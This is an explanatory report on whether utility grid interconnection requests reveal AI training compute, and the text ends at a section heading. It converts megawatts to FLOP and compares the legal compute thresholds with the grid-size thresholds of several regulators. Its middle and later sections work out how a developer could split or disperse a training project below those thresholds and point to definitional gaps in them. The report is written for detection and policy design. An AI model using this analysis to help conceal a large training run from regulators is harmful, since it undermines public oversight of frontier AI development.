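# Splitting AI Computing Across Small Grid Requests and Multiple Sites

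## What a grid request reveals about AI computing, and how a load could be split

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. One cabinet of Nvidia's GB200 chips, a little over two meters tall, uses more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as a cabinet in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI regards power as the most important thing to know about such a site. The two largest sites in its public database now have more than 1,000 megawatts (MW) of capacity each, enough for a city the size of San Diego.

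Most builders eventually get that power from the grid. They apply to a utility or grid operator for a connection, and the application, called a large-load request, records the location and the number of megawatts, often well before any chip is running. This gives governments an early signal of where developers could train large AI models. The signal is weaker for small requests, because utilities study them less closely and some reporting or registration duties begin only at a stated number of megawatts. A builder who kept each request below that threshold, or spread one training run over several smaller sites, would be harder to detect. How much harder depends on what a request contains and how much computing a megawatt can support.

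### From request to power

Procedures differ across the United States, but *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the clean-energy nonprofit RMI, describes six steps that most regions share in some form. The customer, working with the local utility, first submits an inquiry with the proposed location, the size in megawatts, the voltage and the date by which it wants power. The owner of the transmission system (the high-voltage network that moves electricity around a region) then checks whether the distribution grid, the smaller wires that serve homes and businesses, could carry the load. It usually cannot if the load is above roughly 20 MW. Next, the customer files a formal interconnection request, in some places with a study fee and more detail about the project.

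Three studies follow, and the customer often has to commit more money at each. The feasibility study gives a rough cost and timetable. In the system impact study, engineers simulate the whole network with the new load on it, typically at the summer peak, the winter peak and in spring hours when demand is low. They list the lines, transformers and substations that need work and say provisionally who will pay. The facilities study turns that list into construction-level designs and firmer costs. The customer then decides whether to sign an interconnection agreement, which sets out technical requirements, construction duties and payments, and often requires a large deposit or other financial security. Construction, testing and the first flow of power come last. The whole process takes several months to several years.

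By then the utility knows most of the project's electrical details: where it is, how much power it will draw and from what date, what equipment it needs and who has paid for it. It lacks the computing details, because nothing in the steps that RMI describes requires the customer to state which chips it will install or what it will do with them. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab report on connecting large loads (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), lists cryptocurrency mines, vehicle-fleet charging depots and factories alongside data centers, and any of these could request the same megawatts at the same voltage.

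A small request also produces less documentation than a large one. Kahrl and Frick explain that, depending on its size, voltage and location, a load may need no system impact study, or only a study of its local effects. The thresholds they cite for the fuller process range from 1 MW at one Oregon utility to 75 MW in Texas and, for connections below 115 kilovolts, 80 MW in New York. But even a 10 MW load on the distribution grid may need separate studies by a distribution utility, a transmission utility and the regional grid operator. Outsiders can follow the process more easily at some utilities than at others, because some have a formal and transparent process while others handle requests case by case.

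Two common industry practices make grid requests harder to interpret, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. The first is that developers shop around, and may file several requests for one project with the same utility or with several. Kahrl and Frick treat this as a forecasting problem because it makes demand look larger than it is, and they note that utilities often find it hard to tell which requests are duplicates. The duplicates also make it harder for an analyst to find a project split across several requests, because many of the apparent pieces are copies. The second practice is on-site generation. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas turbines and connect to the grid later, so the grid request for such a site can come late or cover only part of the load.

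### Splitting, dispersal and structuring

A builder can divide a project by splitting or dispersal. Splitting means filing one project at one location as several smaller grid requests, such as five 60 MW applications for five buildings on one campus. Dispersal means spreading one computing project over several separate locations, for any reason. The boundary between the two is a convention. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or an operator, using about 10 km as a rule of thumb for "nearby".

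Splitting one site's load across several grid requests doesn't slow the computing, because the chips still sit side by side and can exchange data over short cables. But it leaves evidence, because all the requests concern the same land and probably the same substation, and the local grid has to carry the full load. Dispersing the chips across several sites keeps the load from adding up in any one place, but the builder then needs long-distance links and a separate set of permits, crews and utility negotiations at every site.

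Small grid requests and dispersed sites aren't suspicious in themselves, because a company that just wants power quickly could file requests very similar to those of a company with something to hide. Many companies build a campus in phases and request power for each phase. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* lists several ordinary motives for dispersal. In many places, existing power plants have a few hundred megawatts to spare, but almost nowhere do they have several thousand. Utilities may also prefer smaller contracts because they worry that an AI customer will go bankrupt and leave them with expensive, unused power lines. And requests of 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, which is a strong reason to ask for less.

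The banking equivalent of the second company's conduct is called structuring. A US bank must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government, and some customers break a large sum into smaller ones to avoid the report. Congress made this a crime in 1986. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers structuring done "for the purpose of evading" the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, explains that a customer can be structuring even if the cash doesn't exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

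Purpose is hard to prove from amounts alone. In the manual's example, a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. FFIEC tells banks to look at the nature of the transactions and the history of the account before concluding that this is structuring. Two requests for 74 MW under a 75 MW limit would similarly justify a closer look but prove very little.

Banks also have a blunter tool, aggregation, which counts several transactions as one regardless of motive. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* states that under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), if a bank knows that several cash deposits on one business day come from or on behalf of the same person, and they total more than $10,000, it must treat them as a single transaction, across all its domestic branches. The difficulty is knowing that the deposits are connected. Separately incorporated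 businesses with a common owner count as independent by default. The bank combines their cash only if it finds that they do not really operate independently, for instance if they share staff and an address, or if one repeatedly pays the other's bills. Large construction projects often use a separate company for each site, so anyone who wanted to aggregate grid requests would run into the same default.

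Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, applied the term to AI. They were concerned that a developer could divide a training run among several data centers or cloud companies so that no single one handles a reportable amount of computing. They thought this would be fairly easy to detect if one company owned all the data centers, since it can see its customers' total use, but much harder if several companies had to pool their records.

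### What happens in a training step

A training run is harder to divide than a sum of money because its parts have to keep exchanging data.

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called parameters. To train it, the chips have the model predict a large batch of text piece by piece and compare the predictions with the actual text. They then calculate, for each parameter, in which direction and how strongly a small change would have reduced the error. The resulting list, with one number per parameter, is the gradient. The chips use it to adjust all the parameters slightly, which completes one training step, and then move on to the next batch. A large run repeats this many thousands of times, and a very large one could take more than a million steps.

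No single chip could do this in a reasonable time, so developers give each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch. Each group computes a gradient from its own share. Suppose there are two groups, and one computes that a parameter should rise by 0.3 while the other computes that it should fall by 0.1. The right step for the whole batch is the average, a rise of 0.1, and both groups must apply it. To do this they exchange gradients, which is called synchronization. Without it, the copies would differ after one step, and after a thousand steps they would be two different models, each trained on half the text. In the standard method, synchronization happens at every step, and the amount of data exchanged grows with the size of the model because the gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. This is routine inside one building, but multi-site training, where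 the copies sit in two or more data centers, has to do it over long distances.

Developers of modern AI models now use much of their computing to generate artificial training text and to run reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Epoch AI notes that sites can produce this text and these attempts with much less coordination than the initial training on a large body of text, which it treats as the worst case for a dispersed project.

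### From megawatts to operations

The standard measure of training computation is floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. The number of FLOP a megawatt can support depends on how many chips it powers, how fast they are, how much of that speed training actually uses, and how long the training runs. Epoch AI gives all four figures for a hypothetical training run using 10 gigawatts (10,000 MW).

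The building block is a rack of 72 GB200 chips with a nominal draw of 132 kW. Allowing 10% for other computing equipment, and multiplying by 1.35 for cooling and electrical losses, brings this to about 196 kW of site power. Ten gigawatts then supports about 51,000 racks, or 3.7 million chips. Each rack can perform 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second, so together they have a peak speed of about 2 × 10^22. Training never reaches the peak, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 30%. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds. So:

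2 × 10^22 × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^28 FLOP

Dividing by 10,000 gives roughly 5 × 10^24 FLOP per megawatt over 100 days. The megawatts include cooling, as they normally would in a grid request. The chip speed used here is for 8-bit numbers, without the hardware shortcut for skipping zeros that chipmakers often include in their headline figures. The same chips perform about half as many operations in a 16-bit format, which is more precise and also common.

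One way to check this figure against real sites is to convert it into H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The assumptions above come to roughly 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, the power that goes to the computing equipment alone. Epoch AI estimates about 1,240 per megawatt for Abilene and about 1,180 for Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis. Its estimate for Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana is only about 790, and Amazon largely uses chips of its own design. At the low end, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* entry, on a site in Inner Mongolia, lists 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or fewer than 480 per megawatt. An analyst who knows only the megawatts can therefore misjudge the computing power by a factor of two or three, though knowing the type of chip removes much of that error.

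### The legal compute thresholds

Two laws now impose duties based on how many operations were used to train an AI model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The Commission can amend that number, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated this October. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward it along with the original run, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). For large developers, SB 53 also has a revenue test of $500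 million a year, including affiliates, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

Both thresholds apply to the model, regardless of where the chips are. A developer who trains one model at fourteen sites still has to add up the operations from all fourteen. Dividing the project therefore does not take it outside either law, and could only make a false or missing declaration harder for others to notice.

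These compute thresholds are very low compared with the grid's size limits. At 5 × 10^24 FLOP per megawatt over 100 days, a site of about 2 MW reaches the European threshold, and a site of about 20 MW reaches the Californian one. A single site just under 75 MW could perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, roughly four times the Californian threshold and forty times the European.

That result is fairly robust. Utilization ranges from 17% to 55% across the models in Epoch AI's records, and at 17% the 75 MW site still performs about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The total is also about 2 × 10^26 with 16-bit numbers, and about 1.4 × 10^26 with as little computing per megawatt as at Horinger. Only a combination of these would bring the total to 10^26 or below.

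A developer who wanted to train a model somewhat above the legal thresholds while staying under a 75 MW limit could do so at one ordinary site. Splitting starts to matter for runs well beyond the thresholds. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 200 MW, or three sites under 75 MW. A developer willing to wait could instead use one site just under 75 MW, which would pass 10^27 FLOP if it ran for a year. Such a delay would be a serious disadvantage in a field that moves this fast, but it would leave no second site for anyone to find.

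xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and Epoch AI described it at the time as the largest training run to date. A site just under 75 MW could do that much computing in four to five months. Epoch AI estimated that computing for frontier models was growing about fivefold a year. If that pace has held, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, though this is an extrapolation and the true figure could easily be half or double. A 1,000 MW load could deliver 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

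The thresholds may change. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the European threshold in the following months, that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so. A higher threshold would make grid requests more useful for checking compliance. To finish in 100 days, a run just over a 10^27 threshold would need either a site large enough to exceed every size limit mentioned so far or a deliberate effort to avoid those limits.

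### A 1,000 MW project in pieces

Suppose a project needs 1,000 MW in total and every site must stay below a given limit. With a 75 MW limit, the project needs at least 14 sites, because 13 would draw less than 975 MW. With a 20 MW limit, it needs at least 51, because 50 sites each drawing less than 20 MW would total less than 1,000 MW. By the same reasoning, a 10 MW limit requires at least 101 sites.

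| Every site below | Sites for 1,000 MW | Sites to match Colossus 2 | Most one site could perform in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | 14 | 20 to 25 | about 4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 20 MW | 51 | 75 to 94 | about 10^26 FLOP |
| 10 MW | 101 | 150 to 187 | about 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data center, with 1,246 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's database. New Carlisle follows with 1,037 MW, then Abilene with 824 MW, Meta's Prometheus with 676 MW and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta with 636 MW. These figures exclude cooling and other overhead, which add 20% to 50%, so Colossus 2 would need roughly 1,500 to 1,870 MW from a grid connection or its own turbines. The table gives ranges because this overhead varies. A 1,000 MW grid request therefore corresponds to roughly 670 to 830 MW of IT power, which would place the example project between Prometheus and Abilene, among the five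 largest sites in the world.

Heim and colleagues argued that structuring gets harder as the amount of computing grows. If a compute threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs about ten times as much computing, a developer who wants to keep every share below the threshold has to find more than ten cloud providers with spare capacity. Few such providers exist. This argument works well for limits in FLOP but poorly for limits in megawatts. Each of the fourteen sites in the example would perform more than 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so a cloud provider who counted operations against a 10^26 threshold would notice them all, even though they would all be under a 75 MW size limit. To stay under both limits, the developer would need about fifty sites. The largest cloud companies already run data centers in many regions, so fourteen sites is not many for them.

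Epoch AI's detailed plan splits 10 gigawatts across 23 sites of 300 to 800 MW each, all far above any size limit discussed here. A developer who followed it would gain power but no secrecy. Keeping every site below 75 MW would take 134 sites. Epoch AI only briefly discussed networks of more than a thousand tiny sites, which would need different methods for moving data. It saw little advantage in them, "except perhaps for concealing them".

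The counts in the table will also go out of date quickly. In Epoch AI's data, the record for computing capacity at one site was about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, and Colossus 2 now has 1,475,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, that record doubles every seven months, and the record for IT power doubles every ten. If size limits stay fixed, the number of small sites needed to match the largest campus will also double every ten months, making concealment at the frontier harder. Smaller projects will become easier to conceal, because the difference between the two rates implies that computing per megawatt doubles in roughly two years. At that rate, a single site just under 75 MW might perform close to 10^27 FLOP in 100 days by late 2028.

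## The megawatt limits that trigger a study or a report

The 75 MW limit in the fourteen-site example comes from Texas. Other places set limits from 0.5 MW to 100 MW. Depending on the place, a customer that crosses the limit may have to wait for an engineering study, sign a stricter contract or only file an annual report. The table lists the main limits in force in early December 2026, with voltages in kilovolts (kV).

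| Place | Limit | What it triggers | Who receives the information | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 75 MW or more at one site | Large-load study, and approval before power flows | Local transmission utility and ERCOT | Statewide totals only |
| Texas | 25 MW or more at a common substation | Identification in the grid operator's model | ERCOT | Collected for ERCOT's own use |
| New York | More than 10 MW at 115 kV or above; 80 MW or more below 115 kV | System impact study | NYISO and the transmission owner | Partly; technical data is restricted |
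| Southwest Power Pool | 10 MW or more at 69 kV or below; 50 MW or more above 69 kV | Study as a "high impact large load" | SPP and the transmission owner | Unclear |
| New England | 20 MW or more, with a formal study agreement | Inclusion in the demand forecast | ISO New England | The forecast is |
| Georgia | More than 100 MW | Special contract terms and a regulator's review | Georgia Public Service Commission | Partly |
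| California | No figure in the grid operator's tariff | Each utility's own process | The utility | Varies |
| South Korea | 10 MW or more | Grid impact assessment | The government | Unclear |
| South Korea | 5 MW or more | The national utility may refuse supply | The utility | Not a reporting rule |
| European Union | 500 kW or more of installed IT power | Annual report on energy use | National authorities and an EU database | Totals only |

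### Texas

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) defines a large load as one or more facilities at a single site with a combined peak demand of at least 75 MW. The customer applies to the local transmission utility and supplies a plan showing the steps and dates by which its demand will grow. The utility then studies whether the load would overload any lines, whether the grid would recover from a fault with the load connected, and whether protective equipment would still work. ERCOT reviews the studies and must approve the connection before power flows. An existing facility that adds 75 MW or more goes through the same process. The utility must also tell ERCOT if it finds a large load drawing more than its plan allows.

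Under interim rules that began in March 2022, a load sharing a site with a power plant needed the large-load study at 20 MW. The permanent rules, which took effect on December 15, 2025, set the limit at 75 MW for everyone, so a 40 MW data center beside a gas plant no longer needs the study. A separate rule still requires power plant owners who add 20 MW of load at an existing plant to submit a new study of reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that supports voltage.

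ERCOT publishes a monthly chart of all the large loads in its process, grouped by stage. In November 2025, the loads that had already started drawing power totaled 5,302 MW, about 2% of the load on the chart, which implies a total of around 265,000 MW. The chart helps track the growth of demand, but outsiders can't use it to identify individual projects.

The second Texas limit matters more for detection. ERCOT's *Interconnection Requirements for Large Loads and Modeling Standards* (2024), which the state's utility commission approved in May 2025, sets standards for identifying any site with a peak demand of 25 MW or more at a common substation, with the stated purpose of letting ERCOT see where these loads are. A 74 MW data center therefore avoids the large-load study but still appears in ERCOT's model of the grid. A 1,000 MW project would need at least 41 sites, instead of 14, to keep each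 one below 25 MW. Each site could still perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than California's compute threshold.

Some accounts also mention a 10 MW limit for load forecasting in Texas. Neither ERCOT document contains one, and the table leaves it out.

### Other American limits

New York's limits depend on voltage. NYISO's *Load Interconnection Projects System Impact Study (SIS) Procedure* (2025), a bulletin from the state's grid operator, applies to loads above 10 MW that connect at 115 kV or higher, and to loads of 80 MW or more that connect at a lower voltage. The customer pays a $150,000 deposit and can expect the study to take about nine months. The result isn't binding, and the transmission owner handles everything that follows.

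NYISO also asks what the load is for. Its categories include data centers for AI training or inference (running a finished model), cryptocurrency mines, factories and hydrogen plants. This goes further than the general steps that RMI describes, which never require a customer to discuss its computing. But the bulletin describes no way to verify the answer, and a developer could change what the chips do after the study.

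The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in a band of central states from Oklahoma to North Dakota, also varies its limit with voltage, but in the opposite direction from New York. Its "high impact large load" process begins at 10 MW for connections at 69 kV or below and at 50 MW for higher voltages. A 30 MW data center connecting at 138 kV would need the regional study in New York but wouldn't count as a high impact load in SPP. If it connected at 34.5 kV, the reverse would be true. New York's rule makes sense because its operator is mainly responsible for the high-voltage network and so looks closely at anything that connects there directly. SPP's rule also makes sense because a load of a given size probably strains a low-voltage line more than a high-voltage one.

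New England uses its limit for forecasting. The forecast counts projects of 20 MW or more that have a formal transmission study agreement (ISO New England, 2026). *Update on Large Loads in the 2026 Load Forecast* (Rojo, 2026) describes a quarterly survey in which transmission owners tell the regional operator about prospective large loads. A 20 MW project whose developer has only made inquiries can appear in the survey but not in the forecast.

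In January 2025 the Georgia Public Service Commission approved a rule that lets Georgia Power, Southern Company's largest utility, set special terms for new customers above 100 MW and requires it to send those contracts to the commission for review. This limit concerns contracts, so a customer just below 100 MW still needs whatever engineering studies the connection requires.

The Oregon utility that Kahrl and Frick cite is at the other extreme, with a fuller process that starts at 1 MW. Some operators have no fixed threshold. The California grid operator's tariff doesn't define a large load, and the law firm White & Case's summary, *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*, reports federal regulators' concern that some regions rely on ad hoc study agreements that don't distinguish loads by size. Without a fixed threshold, a developer has no limit to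 stay under, but analysts also lack a consistent set of records to search because the depth of each study depends on an engineer's judgment.

### South Korea and the European Union

In South Korea, a law on distributed energy that took effect in June 2024 requires a grid impact assessment for new customers who want 10 MW or more. Under a separate rule from 2023, the national utility, KEPCO, may refuse to supply a new customer who wants 5 MW or more if the connection would harm the grid. The government adopted these measures partly to steer data centers away from the crowded Seoul region. A Korean company with several data centers in the provinces may therefore be doing what the government wants.

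The European Union's limit is far lower than any of the American ones. Its 2024 regulation on data center reporting covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power. Operators report their IT capacity, energy use and water use to a European database every year. The EU publishes only totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

Half a megawatt of IT power corresponds to roughly 0.6 to 0.75 MW at the grid connection. At the rate worked out earlier, such a site performs between 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, well below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. This is the only rule in the table under which a single site just below the limit couldn't train a model above that threshold in 100 days. Its weakness is that the reports describe data centers that are already running, whereas a grid request comes before construction.

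### From 20 MW to 50 MW in Washington

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power in the United States, while the states regulate sales to final customers. Data centers are final customers, so FERC had long left their connections to the states and utilities.

On October 23, 2025, the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider federal rules for connecting large loads. The proposal generally defined these as loads above 20 MW, according to FERC. It was an advance notice, which an agency issues to get comments before proposing a rule. Nearly 175 companies, states and other groups replied.

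Many wanted a higher limit. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) cites the Michigan utility DTE and the transmission company ITC, which both favored a limit between 50 and 100 MW. Regulators in Nebraska and New Mexico proposed 50 MW. The Illinois attorney general supported either 20 or 50 MW and wanted to include other factors, such as voltage. The energy developer Eolian recommended a minimum voltage between 60 and 100 kV. The highest suggestion was 250 MW, according to the National Law Review.

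The choice of limit matters a lot for detecting divided projects, because a lower limit takes more sites to avoid. A 1,000 MW project could stay below a 250 MW limit with five sites, but would need 21 sites under a 50 MW limit and 51 under a 20 MW one. But RMI's guide puts the usual capacity of the distribution grid at around 20 MW, so a 20 MW limit would cover almost every customer that needs the transmission system, including many ordinary factories.

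On June 18, 2026, FERC chose a middle course. It issued six orders, one for each regional grid operator under its jurisdiction, instead of writing a single national rule. FERC considered it reasonable to define a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer that:

- occupies a single site, behind one or more connection points,
- has a peak demand of 50 MW or more,
- connects at more than 69 kV, and
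- doesn't share its connection with a power plant, since other rules would cover that arrangement.

FERC let each operator choose a limit that suited its local network instead of imposing this definition. Each operator had to justify its existing tariff (its official schedule of terms and prices) or propose changes.

FERC also said that a customer above the limit should pay a nonrefundable application fee and make larger commitments as its study advances, and that the study should take no more than 60 to 90 days. Once connected, the customer would be subject to continuous measurement and hourly demand forecasts, and would need equipment that lets the operator disconnect it remotely in an emergency. According to White & Case, operators would also have to post searchable data on specific large-load additions, including the estimated cost of the grid upgrades, before the loads connect. This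 requirement is the most valuable one for outside observers because it would give the public information on individual projects in regions where it now gets only totals or nothing.

The orders don't cover Texas, where most of the grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction, or areas without a regional grid operator, including Georgia. FERC left the original rulemaking open for those areas. Even if all six operators accept a 50 MW limit, it therefore wouldn't yet apply nationwide.

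### The November 2026 filings

FERC originally gave the operators until mid-August to respond, but allowed more time for those preparing new tariffs. ISO New England filed on November 13, according to its *Large Loads Integration Key Project* page. Four more operators filed on November 16: PJM, which covers 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois; MISO, which covers much of the Midwest and part of the South; and the New York and California operators. SPP followed on November 18 and 19, according to *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026).

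FERC hasn't yet ruled on these proposals, and they don't set a common size limit. ISO New England's description of its filing gives no figure. The only megawatt limit in Gayed's list of key points is PJM's 50 MW cap on netting, which means subtracting a site's own generation from its demand before calculating its transmission charges. The cap affects those charges and doesn't determine which customers need a study or what PJM defines as a large load.

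A separate, earlier proposal makes MISO's position clearer. Howland (2026), in *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*, reported in September that the proposal counts a load as large if it exceeds 50 MW. A large load is also "computational" if its IT equipment accounts for 25 MW or more, which lets MISO apply certain requirements only to data centers. At about 1,250 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, 25 MW corresponds to about 31,000 H100-equivalents. Because only large loads can qualify as computational, a 45 MW data center would fall outside both categories, even if most of its power went to AI chips.

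The new fees and duties give every developer a commercial reason to stay below the limits. MISO's proposal includes a $250,000 nonrefundable application fee, and customers would owe the cost of grid upgrades even if they never built the site. A group of requests just under 50 MW could come from companies that only want to avoid these charges.

Some proposals instead offer large loads faster studies. *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process* (Howland, 2026) describes a 120-day study open only to loads above 200 MW that come with new generation in the same zone, generally the same state. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If these tracks work as planned, developers who need power quickly will have less reason to file several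 small requests, and those who still do will be easier to notice.

PJM also proposed a Large Load Registry, a database that states, utilities and regulators could consult subject to confidentiality rules, according to the American Public Power Association. The registry would have helped PJM run a plan to curtail large loads that didn't bring new generation. Howland (2026) reported in October, in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, that FERC found the curtailment plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. The registry's future is therefore uncertain.

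### NERC registration

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the mandatory reliability standards for the grid in the United States and much of Canada. It enforces them against companies on its register, which traditionally lists power plant owners, transmission companies and grid operators. Data centers that only buy electricity have not normally been included. Registering large data centers would give NERC a list of their owners and let it impose duties on them without going through the local utility.

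NERC has been moving in that direction. It issued an industry alert on large loads in September 2025 and published an assessment of gaps in the existing standards in March 2026. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals on computational loads to FERC in November 2026. NERC needs FERC's approval to change its registration criteria, so no megawatt limit for registering data centers takes effect until FERC approves it.

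### Why the limits differ

Grid operators and regulators set these limits to keep the grid stable and decide who pays for it. None of the American limits is based on how much AI training a site could perform.

The stability problem comes from how data centers react to faults. When lightning strikes a power line, the voltage nearby drops for a fraction of a second. Most older loads stay connected through the dip, but a data center's protective equipment may switch the whole building to backup power. If several hundred megawatts of demand drop off the grid at once, generation exceeds demand, the frequency and voltage rise, and other equipment may disconnect to protect itself. ERCOT reports that data centers and cryptocurrency mines have tended to disconnect during normal voltage disturbances. California's grid operator told FERC that large loads can affect reliability in ways comparable to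 large power plants.

The size of load that causes trouble depends on the local network. A 50 MW load might be barely noticeable near a major transmission line but could be the largest customer for miles at the end of a long rural line. This is why FERC wanted California's definition to reflect the characteristics of the state's own system, and why so many of the limits include a voltage.

A utility may build a substation and new lines for a customer who never arrives or who uses much less power than promised, leaving other customers to pay. Deposits, minimum payments and Georgia's contract reviews are meant to prevent this, and they make sense only for customers large enough to require expensive construction. PJM's netting cap also addresses costs. Its earlier rules put no limit on how much load a customer could offset with its own generation, and FERC accepted 50 MW as the new cutoff, according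 to the National Law Review.

These are the wrong criteria for finding AI computing. The voltage of a data center's grid connection doesn't affect how many operations its chips perform, yet FERC's suggested definition would count a 60 MW data center connected at 138 kV as a large load but not an identical one connected at 69 kV. A limit designed to detect AI training would use IT power and be the same everywhere. Europe's reporting rule comes closest to that, though its purpose is energy efficiency.

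### What a utility learns below the limit

A customer below the limit still has to request power from a utility. In New York, a customer whose load is too small for NYISO's procedure follows the transmission owner's procedure. In Texas, a customer with a load under 75 MW deals with its local utility. In both states, the utility needs basic electrical details to build the connection, so small customers have to supply them too.

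The utility also needs to know who will pay. National Grid, which owns part of New York's network, asks large-load customers for about 10% of the total project cost before it begins engineering and design. The payment leaves a record of a company and a bank account, but the developer may have created that company only for that site.

Once a site is connected, its meter shows how much power it draws. Over a few weeks, the readings from a data center that runs day and night will look quite different from those of a factory with one shift or a depot that charges buses overnight. The readings are a much weaker guide to what the computers are doing, because a cryptocurrency mine can also draw steady power. They do show whether a customer draws more power than it requested, so a developer that asked for 70 MW can't use 150 MW unnoticed.

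A small customer mainly avoids being recorded centrally. For instance, it may never see NYISO's question about AI training, because that question is part of the regional study. If a later phase of the project crosses the limit, NYISO asks about the earlier phases, including those that only the transmission owner studied. Until then, the information stays with the local utility. The United States has roughly 3,000 local utilities, with different forms and confidentiality rules.

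A regional operator can collect some of this information with a survey. New England's survey reaches projects at an early stage without waiting for a formal study request, but Rojo notes that the region's prospective large loads are still few and small. The same survey would be much more work in Texas or Virginia.

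## How the rules treat one project filed as several requests

A megawatt limit works only if regulators agree on what counts as one load. Suppose a developer plans a 140 MW campus in Texas, enough for about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and files a 70 MW request for each half. Each request is under the 75 MW limit, but together they are nearly double it. Whether the two count as one load can depend on whether the buildings share a site, a grid connection or an owner, and on how much the load grows later, but few rules use all of these tests.

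### The same site

ERCOT's definition of a large load covers "one or more facilities at a single site" and applies the 75 MW limit to their "aggregate peak demand". The two halves of the campus in the example add up to 140 MW, so the campus needs the large-load study even though neither half would need it alone. Unlike a prosecutor in a bank structuring case, ERCOT doesn't have to show that the developer meant to avoid the study. Ownership isn't part of the definition either, so filing under two company names shouldn't change the result.

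The definition also describes the load as "behind one or more common points of interconnection or service delivery points", meaning the places where the customer's equipment meets the grid. A campus with two connections can therefore still be one load. But "common" is ambiguous, and if each half had its own line to its own substation, a lawyer could argue that the halves share no common point and are separate loads. The definition doesn't specify how far apart the parts of one site can be, or whether a public road or a strip of someone else's land divides a site. These questions hardly matter for a compact campus on one piece of land, but they would for two buildings 3 km apart.

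The lower Texas limit, 25 MW at a common substation, partly closes this gap. Each 70 MW half exceeds it, so ERCOT would have both in its grid model even if the utility had wrongly treated them as separate and skipped the study.

The definition that FERC suggested in June 2026 covers a customer "located at a single site behind one or more points of interconnection". Because it omits the word "common", a customer's load at one site clearly counts together even if it uses separate power lines. But FERC's definition applies to a customer, while ERCOT's applies to a site, so under FERC's, two subsidiaries of one developer might count as two customers, each with its own 50 MW allowance. Grid operators are writing their own definitions and could close this gap by including affiliated companies.

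In 2025, the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate and the Delaware Division of the Public Advocate asked FERC to apply any limit to a customer's total power requirement across all connections, so that nobody could split a load to stay below it (*Comments of the Pennsylvania Office of Consumer Advocate*). They also supported NERC's definition of a large load, which has no megawatt figure and covers any group of facilities at a single site that could threaten the grid's reliability. Under their proposal, regulators could treat a load below the limit as large if it posed such a risk. This would make the limit harder to plan around, but ordinary builders would be less certain which process applied to them.

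Regulators could also use electrical distance instead of property lines. FERC's order describes a large load as "electrically proximate" to a power plant if the two affect the grid almost as if they were at the same substation, such as when the load is no more than two substations from the plant. FERC wrote this test for a load and a generator, but it could also apply to two data centers. It would fit the physical risk better than a test based on land, because the effect on the grid when loads drop off during a fault doesn't depend on who owns them. The consumer advocates cite a fault on a 230 kV line on July 10, 2024, after which 1,550 MW of large loads dropped off at once, surprising grid operators.

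Engineers in Texas already combine some neighboring loads without deciding whether they belong to one project. When a utility studies a large load, ERCOT requires it to include other large loads in the area that have finished their own studies, signed agreements and paid financial security. The utility may also include other loads if there is good evidence for them, such as a signed agreement. But the process begins only when somebody requests a large load, so if the utility had misclassified both halves of the example campus, neither would trigger a study.

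### The same owner

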